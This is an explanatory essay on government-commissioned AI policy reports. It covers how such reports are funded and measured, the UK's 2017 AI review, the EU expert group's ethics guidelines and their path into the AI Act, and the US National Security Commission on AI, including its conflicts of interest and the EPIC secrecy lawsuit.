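# Government-commissioned reports on AI policy: who pays for them, how they are made, and what governments and companies do with them

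## What a government-commissioned AI report is and how its influence is counted

A commissioned report is a document that a public body asks for by law, contract or formal request, and that people outside its regular staff write or lead. Governments have long ordered such reports on intelligence failures, pensions and military bases, and since about 2017 also on artificial intelligence. The US Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the State Department later paid a small company, Gladstone AI, for a plan to contain the dangers of advanced AI. Britain, California, the European Union and groups of governments acting together have also sought advice on AI from outside experts. Most of these reports end in recommendations that hardly anyone is legally required to follow.

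The weight a report deserves depends partly on who paid for it, who chose the authors, who could change the text and who had to reply once it came out. These arrangements differ a good deal between kinds of report.

### The routes to a report

A statutory commission is a temporary body that a law creates, with appointed members, its own staff and a duty to report. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a survey by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists 174 of them since 1989, including commissions that plan anniversaries as well as those that study policy. Congress pays for them, and each costs from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million. The cost depends a good deal on staff. The commission on the September 11 attacks had 80 full-time employees, while some commissions have almost none. Most commissioners are unpaid apart from expenses. Party leaders in the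 House and Senate usually help choose them, and some are members of Congress. The commissioners decide what their report says, and in most cases Congress does not have to act on it or even respond.

Congress can let a commission's recommendations take effect without voting to approve them. Five times between 1988 and 2005, it set up commissions to list military bases for closure. Once the president approved a list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the entire list. The 2018 AI commission had no comparable power.

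Many security commissions are created by a few pages of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the US defense law. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year with votes from both parties, members try to attach other proposals to it. One NDAA can therefore create a commission, and a later one can enact its recommendations. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the NDAA for 2019 to work out a strategy for defending the country in cyberspace. Nine months after the commissioners published their report, Congress put 22 of their provisions into the NDAA for 2021.

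A contracted report, such as Gladstone AI's, is one that an agency buys from a firm or research institute. The agency pays from its own budget, chooses the supplier (usually by competition, sometimes directly) and writes the mandate, which sets what the report must cover, who it is for and when it is due. Officials commonly comment on drafts before accepting the report, and the contract determines whether the supplier may publish it. Even a supplier that controls the final text has a reason to take the comments seriously, because it may want another contract. Once the agency has accepted the report and paid for it, no one is obliged to respond to the recommendations.

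A minister or agency head names the specialists on an expert panel, who are often unpaid, and civil servants organise the meetings and may help with the drafting. The members sign the text. Whether the government responds depends on what it promised at the start. An intergovernmental panel spreads the cost and the nominations over many countries, and governments can edit its text quite openly. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments can copy that arrangement for AI or let a scientific chair make the final decisions on the text. No single government has to respond in either case.

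Legislators also write reports themselves, through committees or temporary task forces. The legislature funds these groups, and its leaders or parties choose the members. The members hear outside witnesses and then agree on the text, though a minority can dissent. The Congressional Research Service excludes such groups from its list of commissions because they are part of Congress. In Britain, the government by convention replies to a parliamentary select committee's report within two months. Most commissions in Washington have no similar assurance of a reply.

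### The disclaimer

Contracted reports and many panel reports carry a standard disclaimer near the front saying that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the body that paid. This is usually true, in that no official has adopted the proposals. The disclaimer also lets an agency pay for an idea too drastic to propose in its own name, see how people react, adopt the parts it likes and avoid defending the rest. Authors benefit too, because it supports their claim to independence. But it doesn't tell readers how heavily officials commented on the drafts, and it does little to stop headline writers from putting "government-commissioned" in front of a proposal that the government has been careful not to endorse.

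### What outsiders can see

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already holds without giving a reason, and the agency must justify withholding them. *Access to Government Information* (Stuessy, 2023) describes the act's nine exemptions. The three that seem most likely to apply to a report on AI cover properly classified information on defense or foreign policy, trade secrets and confidential business information, and internal government papers that an agency could withhold from an opponent in court. The act covers executive agencies but not Congress, so a requester could in principle obtain a consultant's report from a State Department file but not a House task force's drafts. Requesters also cannot obtain records that officials never made or have already destroyed. Agencies received 838,164 requests in fiscal year 2021, so requesters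 may have to wait.

When an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency blacks out that part and releases the rest as a redacted version. Authors who work with secret material can also put it in a classified annex, which only people with a security clearance may read, so that the main text can circulate freely. Readers without clearance cannot tell whether the annex holds the real evidence for a recommendation or adds very little.

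The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires disclosure without a request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, Congress passed the act in 1972 amid concern that advisory committees duplicated one another and escaped oversight. A committee under the act must file a public charter, open its meetings and papers in most circumstances, and have members whose points of view are "fairly balanced". About 1,000 such committees are active in a given year. The act does not cover groups made up only of federal employees or committees created by the National Academy of Sciences, and Congress can exempt others by name.

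According to Stuessy, the definition covers committees, panels, task forces and "other similar" groups. A single company under contract does not clearly fit, so an agency that would rather not hold open meetings has a reason to buy a report instead of convening a panel. It is less clear how the two laws apply to a commission that Congress creates, and a lawsuit over the 2018 AI commission tested both.

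### What officials do with advice

Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent years studying how government uses research, thought officials seldom made a decision by asking an expert and acting on the answer. In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Two years later Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. AcaWiki's summary of that article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions for a commissioned study to settle a decision: a well-defined choice, people with the authority to make it, a question that depends on information, clear findings that arrive before those people decide, and no strong political interest on the other side. Weiss called the expectation that studies would settle decisions this way "wildly optimistic". Studies did sometimes have a direct effect,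 though usually on narrow, low-level decisions.

Weiss argued that research more often changes how people see a problem. Its concepts spread among informed people over the years until officials think in those terms without remembering where they came from. Weiss had reservations about this, because wrong generalisations spread in the same way. This kind of influence is also very hard to count. If legislators learn from a report to think of AI models as something a foreign power might steal, that may matter more than all the report's numbered recommendations, but it will not appear in a table of enacted laws.

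Officials may also order a report to justify a decision or to put one off. Weiss described agencies that used research to support a position they already held, to deflect criticism, or to borrow the prestige of well-known researchers. Boswell (2008) developed such observations into a theory in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*. In this theory, an organisation's use of knowledge is instrumental when it wants to improve what it does, substantiating when it needs support for a preference that others contest, and legitimising when it wants to look like the sort of body that makes sound decisions.

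Boswell also offers signs for telling these uses apart. Decision-makers who use research instrumentally follow it closely and do not much care whether anyone notices. Those who want legitimacy publicise it widely but have looser ties to the researchers. Those who want support for a position publicise it selectively. This is a helpful rule of thumb. For example, a grand launch followed by no apparent interest from the officials who would have to act should raise suspicion. But the evidence for these signs is limited to one case, immigration policy in the European Commission, which Boswell chose because symbolic uses were especially likely there. Boswell called the study a first "plausibility probe".

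American critics of commissions make the complaint about delay more bluntly. They argue that legislators appoint a commission to take credit for addressing a controversy without taking a side. Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to two presidents, used to joke about a departing president who leaves his successor three envelopes to open in successive crises. The advice in the first is to blame your predecessor, in the second to appoint a commission, and in the third to prepare three envelopes.

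The joke comes from Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), which argues that it is unfair. Tama's opening example illustrates why a sponsor's motive is a poor guide to a report's effect. In 2004, after inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, George W. Bush appointed a commission, mainly to relieve political pressure in an election year. Democrats objected that its mandate left out the White House's own handling of intelligence. Yet the commission's 74 proposals led to a national security branch in the FBI, which the bureau's director had opposed, and a new national security division in the Justice Department. Officials told Tama that neither would have happened without the report.

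### When commissions get results

Tama examined all 51 US national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration and the end of 2006. Commissions had more effect when they followed a disaster or scandal, when the executive branch created them, and when their mandates were narrow. Tama argues that a crisis makes the status quo unpopular and leaves politicians looking for a proposal to support, and that a small, quickly appointed panel with a limited task can agree on one before their interest fades. The commissioners' political credibility mattered more than their technical expertise. Citing Tama's work, FDD reports that, on average, about half of the recommendations from the most favourable type, crisis commissions created by the executive branch, were implemented. Where no crisis came first, about 31% were fully adopted.

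Other scholars are gloomier. Amy Zegart reviewed twelve major commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks, and found that most reached similar conclusions and had little effect. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In a set of reviews of Tama's book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), Erik Dahl points out that Tama asks only whether a commission led to new laws or policies, not whether those did any good. A panel on the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa counts as a success by this measure because funding for embassy security rose, although the panel did not change the country's view of terrorism before 2001. An older study by Thomas Wolanin counted commissions that had at least one important recommendation acted on, and found that about half of 99 did. That is a much easier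 test to meet than having half of all recommendations adopted.

If Tama is right, a typical commission on AI starts at a disadvantage because Congress creates it, no disaster has come first, and the subject is enormous. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, from October 2026, Baird calls for a bipartisan commission with a first report after six months, and cites the end of the Cold War and the September 11 attacks as precedents. Warnings from AI executives are alarming, but they are not yet a disaster or a scandal in Tama's sense. Six months is also very little time. Mark Montgomery, who ran the Solarium commission's staff, told FDD that a "shocking number" of commissions take 12 to 18 months to finish setup work that should take two.

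Solarium does not fit Tama's pattern well, since it too came from Congress, with a broad mandate and no crisis behind it. Its staff turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, and its members included legislators on the committees that write the NDAA. The commission also had some luck, because the pandemic disrupted ordinary lobbying and people with a defense bill to fill found Solarium's text ready to use. This account is likely to be flattering, since it comes largely from the commission's own people, through a think tank that houses its successor project, but the provisions did become law.

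### Counting what happened

Uptake is what officials do with a recommendation. They may enact it, adopt part of it, welcome it without acting on it, ignore it or reject it. Measuring uptake as a percentage may be harder than it sounds.

In September 2020 the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan group from the House Armed Services Committee, published 14 recommendations, divided into 55 more specific ones. One would have required every major weapons programme to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received money. Another was for a global treaty on AI. Eighteen months later the Future of Defense Task Force (2022) assessed its own recommendations and judged 14 of the 55 fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 partly implemented or started, and 7 stalled or facing serious barriers. Its co-chairs, Seth Moulton and Jim Banks, sent the results to the committee's leaders.

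The success rate is therefore either 25% (14 out of 55) or 87% (14 plus 34 out of 55), depending on what counts as success. The higher figure includes recommendations at the "starting implementation" stage, for which the task force required only a significant effort to begin writing the recommendation into law or policy. Even the lower figure is generous in places. The first achievement in the task force's summary is a law ordering the Pentagon to report on its outdated weapons systems, which, according to the summary, will mean little unless the Pentagon then retires some. Two more of the listed achievements are new commissions.

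A score of this kind also doesn't distinguish influence from coincidence. One of the 55 items was to extend New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia, and negotiate a successor. The two countries extended it in February 2021, but Joe Biden had promised during his campaign to seek an extension, so the task force is unlikely to have made any difference.

The task force borrowed its five-step scale from Solarium, whose scorers have repeated the exercise every year since 2021. The NDAA for 2021 gave the commission the job of reviewing its own progress, and a project called CSC 2.0, housed at FDD, has carried on with it. Jiwon Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives these shares for the original 82 recommendations:

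| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Progress limited | Significant barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28% | 26.8% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28% | 22% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% | 11% | 2.4% |

The last row shows that the number of fully implemented recommendations fell from 39 in 2024 to 29 in 2025. Such a fall should be rare under the written definition, by which a recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order or someone has taken other "definitive action". In practice, the scorers withdrew credit as agencies lost money, staff and leadership. One recommendation was to strengthen the government's centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats. The Biden administration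 re-established the centre, but in August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced its closure. A single count after eighteen months, like the task force's, would have missed such a reversal.

The Solarium scorers also have a stake in the results. Ma describes the project as both assessing the commission's work and advocating for it, and lists five requests to the Trump administration and Congress before giving the scores. An advocate's bias would not necessarily raise the scores, because a falling score is a good argument for restoring a budget.

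The most widely repeated summaries of how many recommendations were implemented are also the least precise. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Annual Assessments* page gives about 35% for 2021, close to Ma's headline figure for 2025, but the 2021 figure includes recommendations that were nearly implemented and Ma's does not. In October 2025, the month of Ma's report, FDD wrote in its memo that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented". Ma's figures for the original 82 come to about 70%, even counting those nearly implemented. Ma also writes that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those in later white papers, are implemented or nearly so, but the chart beside that sentence shows 42 implemented and 37 nearly implemented, which is 68%.

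## The first expert reviews in Britain and the European Union, 2017 to 2019

Britain's first commissioned review of AI, in 2017, would score well on most of these scales, because ministers paid for much of what it proposed, an outcome they had themselves made fairly likely. *Government urged to create dedicated AI programme for public sector* (Trendall, 2017) reported that Greg Clark, the business secretary, and Karen Bradley, the culture secretary, commissioned the review. They gave the job to Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the technology division of the company BenevolentAI. Ministers asked how AI could "best thrive and grow in the UK", according to the UK government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), which calls the review "independent" in its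 text and "industry-led" in its headline. An official paper had already named AI as a major opportunity that January, so the reviewers did not have to persuade anyone of the general direction.

Hall and Pesenti published 18 recommendations in October 2017, covering skills, access to data, research and the use of AI by businesses and public services. Pesenti said they had concentrated on proposals that were "practicable and deliverable". The Royal Society's *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) welcomed the review as consistent with several of the society's earlier recommendations, which it had contributed to the review.

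The government replied in 2018 with a "sector deal", a set of joint commitments by ministers, companies and universities. The *AI Sector Deal* puts the package at up to £0.95 billion, including up to £342 million from existing budgets. Its foreword was signed by two ministers, Hall, and Pesenti, who was by then a vice president at Facebook. Reviewers rarely co-sign the official response to their own review, and doing so made it harder for them to criticise the response.

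By May 2021 the government could list a good deal that it had set up or funded. Its *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) includes:

- an AI Council of outside advisers, with Hall as its "skills champion", working alongside a new Office for AI inside government
- 16 centres for doctoral training, with up to £100 million behind them, to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years
- £46 million for research fellowships named after Alan Turing
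- up to 2,500 places on courses for graduates converting to AI and data science, and master's places paid for by companies.

The review achieved less on data. It had proposed "data trusts", arrangements for organisations to share data with agreed rights and duties, and the government ran three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in one London borough. Trendall's article had highlighted a recommendation for a dedicated programme to help the public sector use AI. A review of the subject, some guidance and a new purchasing system followed. The list is also the government's own and mostly counts money and places announced, so it does not show whether the British AI industry grew faster as a result.

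Ministers created a separate body for ethics, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which they presented as going further than the review. A later government kept the emphasis on growth when, within days of winning the 2024 election, it commissioned Matt Clifford to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

### The European Commission's 52 experts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave its experts a harder task. In March 2018 it advertised for members of a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which would write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and then recommend policies and investments to governments. The recommendations were to be used in making policy and evaluating laws, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and chose 52 unpaid members, who started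 work in June.

How many of them came from industry depends on who is counting. Slides by Metzinger (2019), one of the members, give 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. That makes industry 44%. Adding the trade associations brings it to 26, or exactly half, as Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, pointed out. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had worked at Nokia and sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Only four members were ethicists or philosophers. (The US commission on AI, created the same year, had industry members too.)

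The Commission later defended the group's mix of members in an answer to a member of the European Parliament. Breton (2022), the commissioner responsible, wrote that the group needed knowledge of business, law, research and data protection, and that covering companies of different sizes and sectors took a fair number of seats. He added that people who applied in a personal capacity had to declare their interests, which officials examined. People representing an organisation were assessed on competence and seniority, since they were there to speak for its interests. That distinction is reasonable, but the checks on individuals did not end concerns about conflicts of interest. A press investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, later reported that some of the academics, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies.

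### Draft, final text and the "red lines"

The group published a draft of its guidelines on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people, and published the final version on 8 April 2019. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The final guidelines are voluntary and define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability"), seven requirements based on those principles, and a list of questions based on the requirements for developers to work through.

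Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, criticized the result as soon as it came out. In an op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called it a compromise "of which I am not proud", though also the best document of its kind in the world. He defined "ethics washing" as holding ethical debates in order to delay or replace regulation. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Klöver and Fanta list four of them: research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens by the state, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI that conceals what it is. Metzinger wrote that Ala-Pietilä first asked gently whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that industry members and others who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted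 on removing the phrase "red lines" as well.

Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported this account, telling Klöver and Fanta that industry members had played down the risks of AI. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, as one of those who got the phrase removed. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to Klöver and Fanta, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised the guidelines as the work of "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group".

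The fullest reply came from Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian member, who answered *Ethics washing made in Europe* on a mailing list in April 2019 and called many of its statements false and offensive. He said the group had worked by consensus and voted only once, on a minor point. Any member could have recorded a dissent or declined to sign, but nobody did, including Metzinger. Quintarelli added that members had ample room to contest the wording and had once spent two hours changing a "must" to a "should". That example gives some support to *Ethics washing made in Europe*. Quintarelli remembered a discussion of a few minutes about "non-negotiable" and "red lines", and no recorded objection.

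Quintarelli also complained that Metzinger had never raised these criticisms inside the group and had saved them for the press on publication day. The second claim is wrong, because Metzinger had presented slides at the European Parliament on 19 March, three weeks before publication, in which he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

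The published draft had five principles and ten requirements, which the group cut to four and seven in the final version, largely by merging them. The draft discussed the worrying uses of AI in its first chapter, alongside rights and principles, and acknowledged that members disagreed about them. The final version moved them to a closing section of examples, after the benefits of AI. Both versions called these uses "critical concerns", so the phrase "red lines" had probably been removed before the draft was published, and the 500 commenters had no chance to object to its removal. The group's rules also kept what individual members said in meetings confidential, so outsiders cannot check which members pressed for which changes.

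The pressure over the section on long-term risks, by contrast, came largely from academics. Metzinger and others had written about machines that might become conscious or escape human control. Floridi and another ethicist, Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. When the op-ed resurfaced on the mailing list in a 2022 thread, *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, Quintarelli recalled that the group had two pages on the subject and that nearly everyone took it about as seriously as chemtrails. The group reduced the passage to a footnote saying that many members found such risks unrealistic. Quintarelli had talked colleagues out of "science fiction". Smuha also describes the dispute over long-term risks as the sharpest disagreement, both in the group and among the public.

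Metzinger's charge is therefore believable for the red lines, where two members from different camps give much the same account and Quintarelli disputes the motive more than the deletion. But it does not explain everything that was left out. Consensus gave a determined minority considerable power over the wording, and others besides company representatives used it.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

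The Commission endorsed the guidelines on the day they appeared. The group's policy and investment recommendations followed on 26 June 2019 and were bolder. They asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals and to regulate AI according to its risk, and called for a single European market in trustworthy AI. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting them, which must have been difficult because DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws.

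For a while it looked as if the Commission would use little of this. Two members, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its white paper of February 2020. Quintarelli, who agreed with Metzinger about very little, also thought politicians had taken up only a small part of the recommendations.

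The guidelines lasted better. The Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law for the whole EU, in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its preamble cites the guidelines by name and repeats the seven requirements, now called principles. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025), a paper on auditing AI that works with geographic data, finds that legislators also translated them into binding duties for "high-risk" systems in Articles 8 to 15. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The match is closer for some requirements than for others:

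| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Nearest binding duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and management of data (Article 10) |
| Transparency | Information for the organisations that use the system (Article 13) |
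| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | In part: checks for bias in data (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None in Articles 8 to 15 |
| Accountability | In part: technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12) |

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the guidelines the "backbone" of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. It notes that Recital 165 encourages companies to voluntarily adopt some of what legislators left out of the binding articles. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties. The binding duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

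The Act also kept the phrase "trustworthy AI", and its first article makes promoting such AI one of the law's purposes. The experts had chosen the term to replace "trusted AI", the wording in their original assignment. In a passage reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the term "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. But in July 2021 Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that the basic European idea was exactly right, because Europe might be able to sell ethical technology.

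Several of the red lines deleted in 2019 also became law. Article 5 of the Act bans social scoring and, with some exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The deletions may have delayed these rules, and the group was one of many asking for such bans. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts military uses. The long-term risks did not enter the Act through the guidelines, and legislators added rules for the most capable general-purpose models only during later negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT.

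## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

In August 2018, two months after the European Commission's experts started work, the US Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Congress gave it a very different assignment, which was to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. Congress had evidently decided that the country needed more AI. The law listed nine subjects to cover, including ethics, the risks of military use, competitiveness, research funding, the workforce and data standards.

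McFadden (2019), the judge in a later lawsuit, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, summarised the commission's terms. It had 15 seats. The defense secretary filled two, the commerce secretary one, and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of six congressional committees one each. Congress provided $10 million from the Pentagon's budget, although the commission was not part of the Pentagon. An initial report was due within 180 days and an interim one in August 2019. The commissioners had to publish their reports but could add a classified annex. The commission was to close in October 2020.

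The commission started slowly. Officials had until 13 November 2018 to appoint its members. In December the Pentagon still would not comment on the membership, so Inside Defense looked for the names in congressional records. The full commission first met on 11 March 2019, seven months after the president signed the law. It delivered its initial report that July and its interim report in November, both late. In the next NDAA, Congress extended the commission by a year, to October 2021, and asked for the final report by March 2021.

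Finding staff was easier. Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, had been chief of staff to the national security adviser H.R. McMaster. In AI Today (2025), a magazine that promotes the commission's private successor, he recalled that federal agencies agreed almost immediately to lend him people, though such requests usually take months.

### The members and their interests

Eric Schmidt, who had run Google and later chaired its parent company, Alphabet, became the commission's chair. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. Four other members held senior jobs at large technology companies:

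- Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle
- Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business
- Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud business
- Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft's research labs.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns on privacy, has the full list on its case page. The other nine members were mostly heads of research institutions, investors and former officials. Chris Darby, for example, ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundations, came closest to representing civil society.

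Critics questioned the commission's independence. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Tech Policy Press that the members were basically past and present managers of big technology companies. That is an exaggeration, since only five of the 15 members, including Schmidt, fit the description. But Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, a critique published by EPIC, points out that companies such as Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defense contracts and stood to profit from the commission's recommendations.

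Most of the criticism was about Schmidt, who continued to invest in AI companies while he was chair. CNBC and Protocol reported on these investments in October 2022, a year after the commission closed. That December Warren (2022), a Democratic senator, summarised their findings in a letter to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. The Air Force had selected Rebellion for contracts worth up to $950 million, though the company may have received far less. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt was chair. Schmidt had personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI. In all, he and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies.

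Warren called this a clear conflict of interest, because the commission had urged the government to spend much more on AI and some of the money could reach Schmidt's companies. The letter does not identify any recommendation that Schmidt shaped to help a particular firm. Warren explains that members of Pentagon advisory boards may not take part in a "particular matter" that affects their finances, but it is unclear whether a general call for more AI spending counts as one.

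Schmidt had disclosed his interests to the government, though not to the public, which partly answers the criticism. Warren acknowledges that he told the government about Beacon. EPIC (2021) learned through a records request that his ethics form was 38 pages long, and says such forms usually run to a dozen pages at most. Officials withheld the whole form, so outsiders knew only that he had many investments. Warren reasonably asked Austin whether any commissioner had received an ethics waiver, but Austin may have been the wrong person to ask because the commission was not part of the Defense Department.

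Another accusation came from a watchdog group, the Tech Transparency Project. Its *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* says that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million in 2019 into an investment connected to Chinese AI, while he was warning Americans about China's ambitions. The fund manager, Hillhouse, told Quartz that the portfolio contained no Chinese AI companies. When the reporter asked whether that had also been true when Schmidt invested, a spokesperson at first didn't answer. The spokesperson later said that the portfolio had never held any "pure AI companies", which doesn't rule out companies for which AI is only part of the business.

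The best defense of the US commission's membership is probably the one the European Commission gave for its own experts, that a group advising on an industry needs people who know it. Few people in 2018 knew more about building large AI systems than Horvitz or Moore. Even John Davisson, the EPIC lawyer who became one of the US commission's most persistent critics, accepted that private industry deserved a voice, but he complained that hardly anyone on the commission would argue for limits.

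### The lawsuit over secrecy

In February 2019, before the commissioners had held a full meeting, EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's records and for notice of its meetings. The department said it could not answer in the usual time, and it refused to expedite the request because EPIC had not shown that the information would lose its value if released later. In September EPIC sent a similar request to the commission, which acknowledged it but did nothing more, and EPIC sued sixteen days later.

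By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings, including working group meetings, and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 and announced none of these meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The case went to Trevor McFadden, a federal district judge in Washington. In October 2019 he refused to order an immediate release of records because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm. But the hearing revealed that the commission had no system for answering FOIA requests and that the government did not think FOIA applied to the commission. McFadden decided to rule first on whether it did.

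FOIA applies only to an "agency", which the act defines to include any "establishment in the executive branch". Congress used almost exactly those words when it created the commission. "Congress could have hardly been clearer," McFadden wrote on 3 December 2019. The same NDAA created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and expressly exempted it from FOIA, so Congress could have exempted this commission too. The government argued that a purely advisory body lacked the independent authority needed to count as an agency. McFadden replied that courts used that test for units inside the White House, and the commission was not one of them.

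The government's lawyers then argued nearly the opposite about FACA, the law that requires advisory committees to hold open meetings. They said that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee.

McFadden rejected this on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He explained that American law defines an agency in more than one way. Under the older definition, an agency has substantial independent authority, such as the power to make binding decisions. Congress adopted a wider definition in 1974, but only for FOIA. The commission fit only the wider definition, because it had no power beyond studying a subject and making recommendations. Nothing in the law or in earlier cases prevented such a body from also being an advisory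 committee.

McFadden wrote that the commission fit FACA's definition of an advisory committee "like a glove", because Congress had set it up by law to advise the president. Congress had again exempted Solarium but not the AI commission, and it did not add an exemption when it extended the commission's life. The government also argued that the commission fell under an exception for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden answered that the commissioners were neither permanent nor part-time in the usual sense, since they had other jobs, met every couple of months and worked for a temporary body.

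The remaining complaint was that the two laws would interfere with each other. McFadden compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because it would look backward for records under FOIA and forward to its next meetings under FACA. He called the duties "complementary, not conflicting". FACA incorporates FOIA's exemptions, so a committee can still withhold classified material. He answered the concern about extra work by noting that federal prosecutors manage to follow several overlapping sets of disclosure rules. He ordered the commission to give timely notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

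### What the records showed

The commission gave EPIC 14 sets of records between January 2020 and February 2021. The first contained 105 pages, including an email exchange about a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised the EU's main privacy law. The commission blacked out the writers' names. Later releases included working-group papers and emails by Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt. EPIC said Schmidt's emails showed his close relationship with members of Congress.

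One report about China described the consequences of its AI surveillance as "draconian", but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI and streets full of cameras good infrastructure for smart cities. A presentation from an outside group recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and "sociometers", devices that employees wear so that software can track their conversations and movements. Both documents are embarrassing, but commissions receive a lot of bad advice, and neither shows what the commissioners thought. EPIC, which won the lawsuit, also chose what to highlight from thousands of pages. The records contain no obvious scandal and are more useful as evidence of who was speaking to the commission while its meetings were closed.

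After the June ruling, the commissioners worked much more openly. According to the preface to the commission's *Final Report*, they held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, answered more than two dozen FOIA requests, released over 2,500 pages and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The preface presents transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles but does not mention the lawsuit.

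The drafts gave outsiders something to respond to. In October 2020, the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other research groups concerned with the risks of AI praised the commission's papers on the pandemic and asked it to cover infectious disease and other unconventional threats in the final report. But the commissioners did not have to admit the public until after they had set up their working groups, published an interim report and sent Congress their first recommendations.

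In the NDAA for 2022, Congress created the next commission of this type, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2023). It placed this one in the legislative branch, which FOIA does not cover. Congress may have had other reasons for this choice, but an outsider who wanted that commission's emails could not have repeated EPIC's argument.

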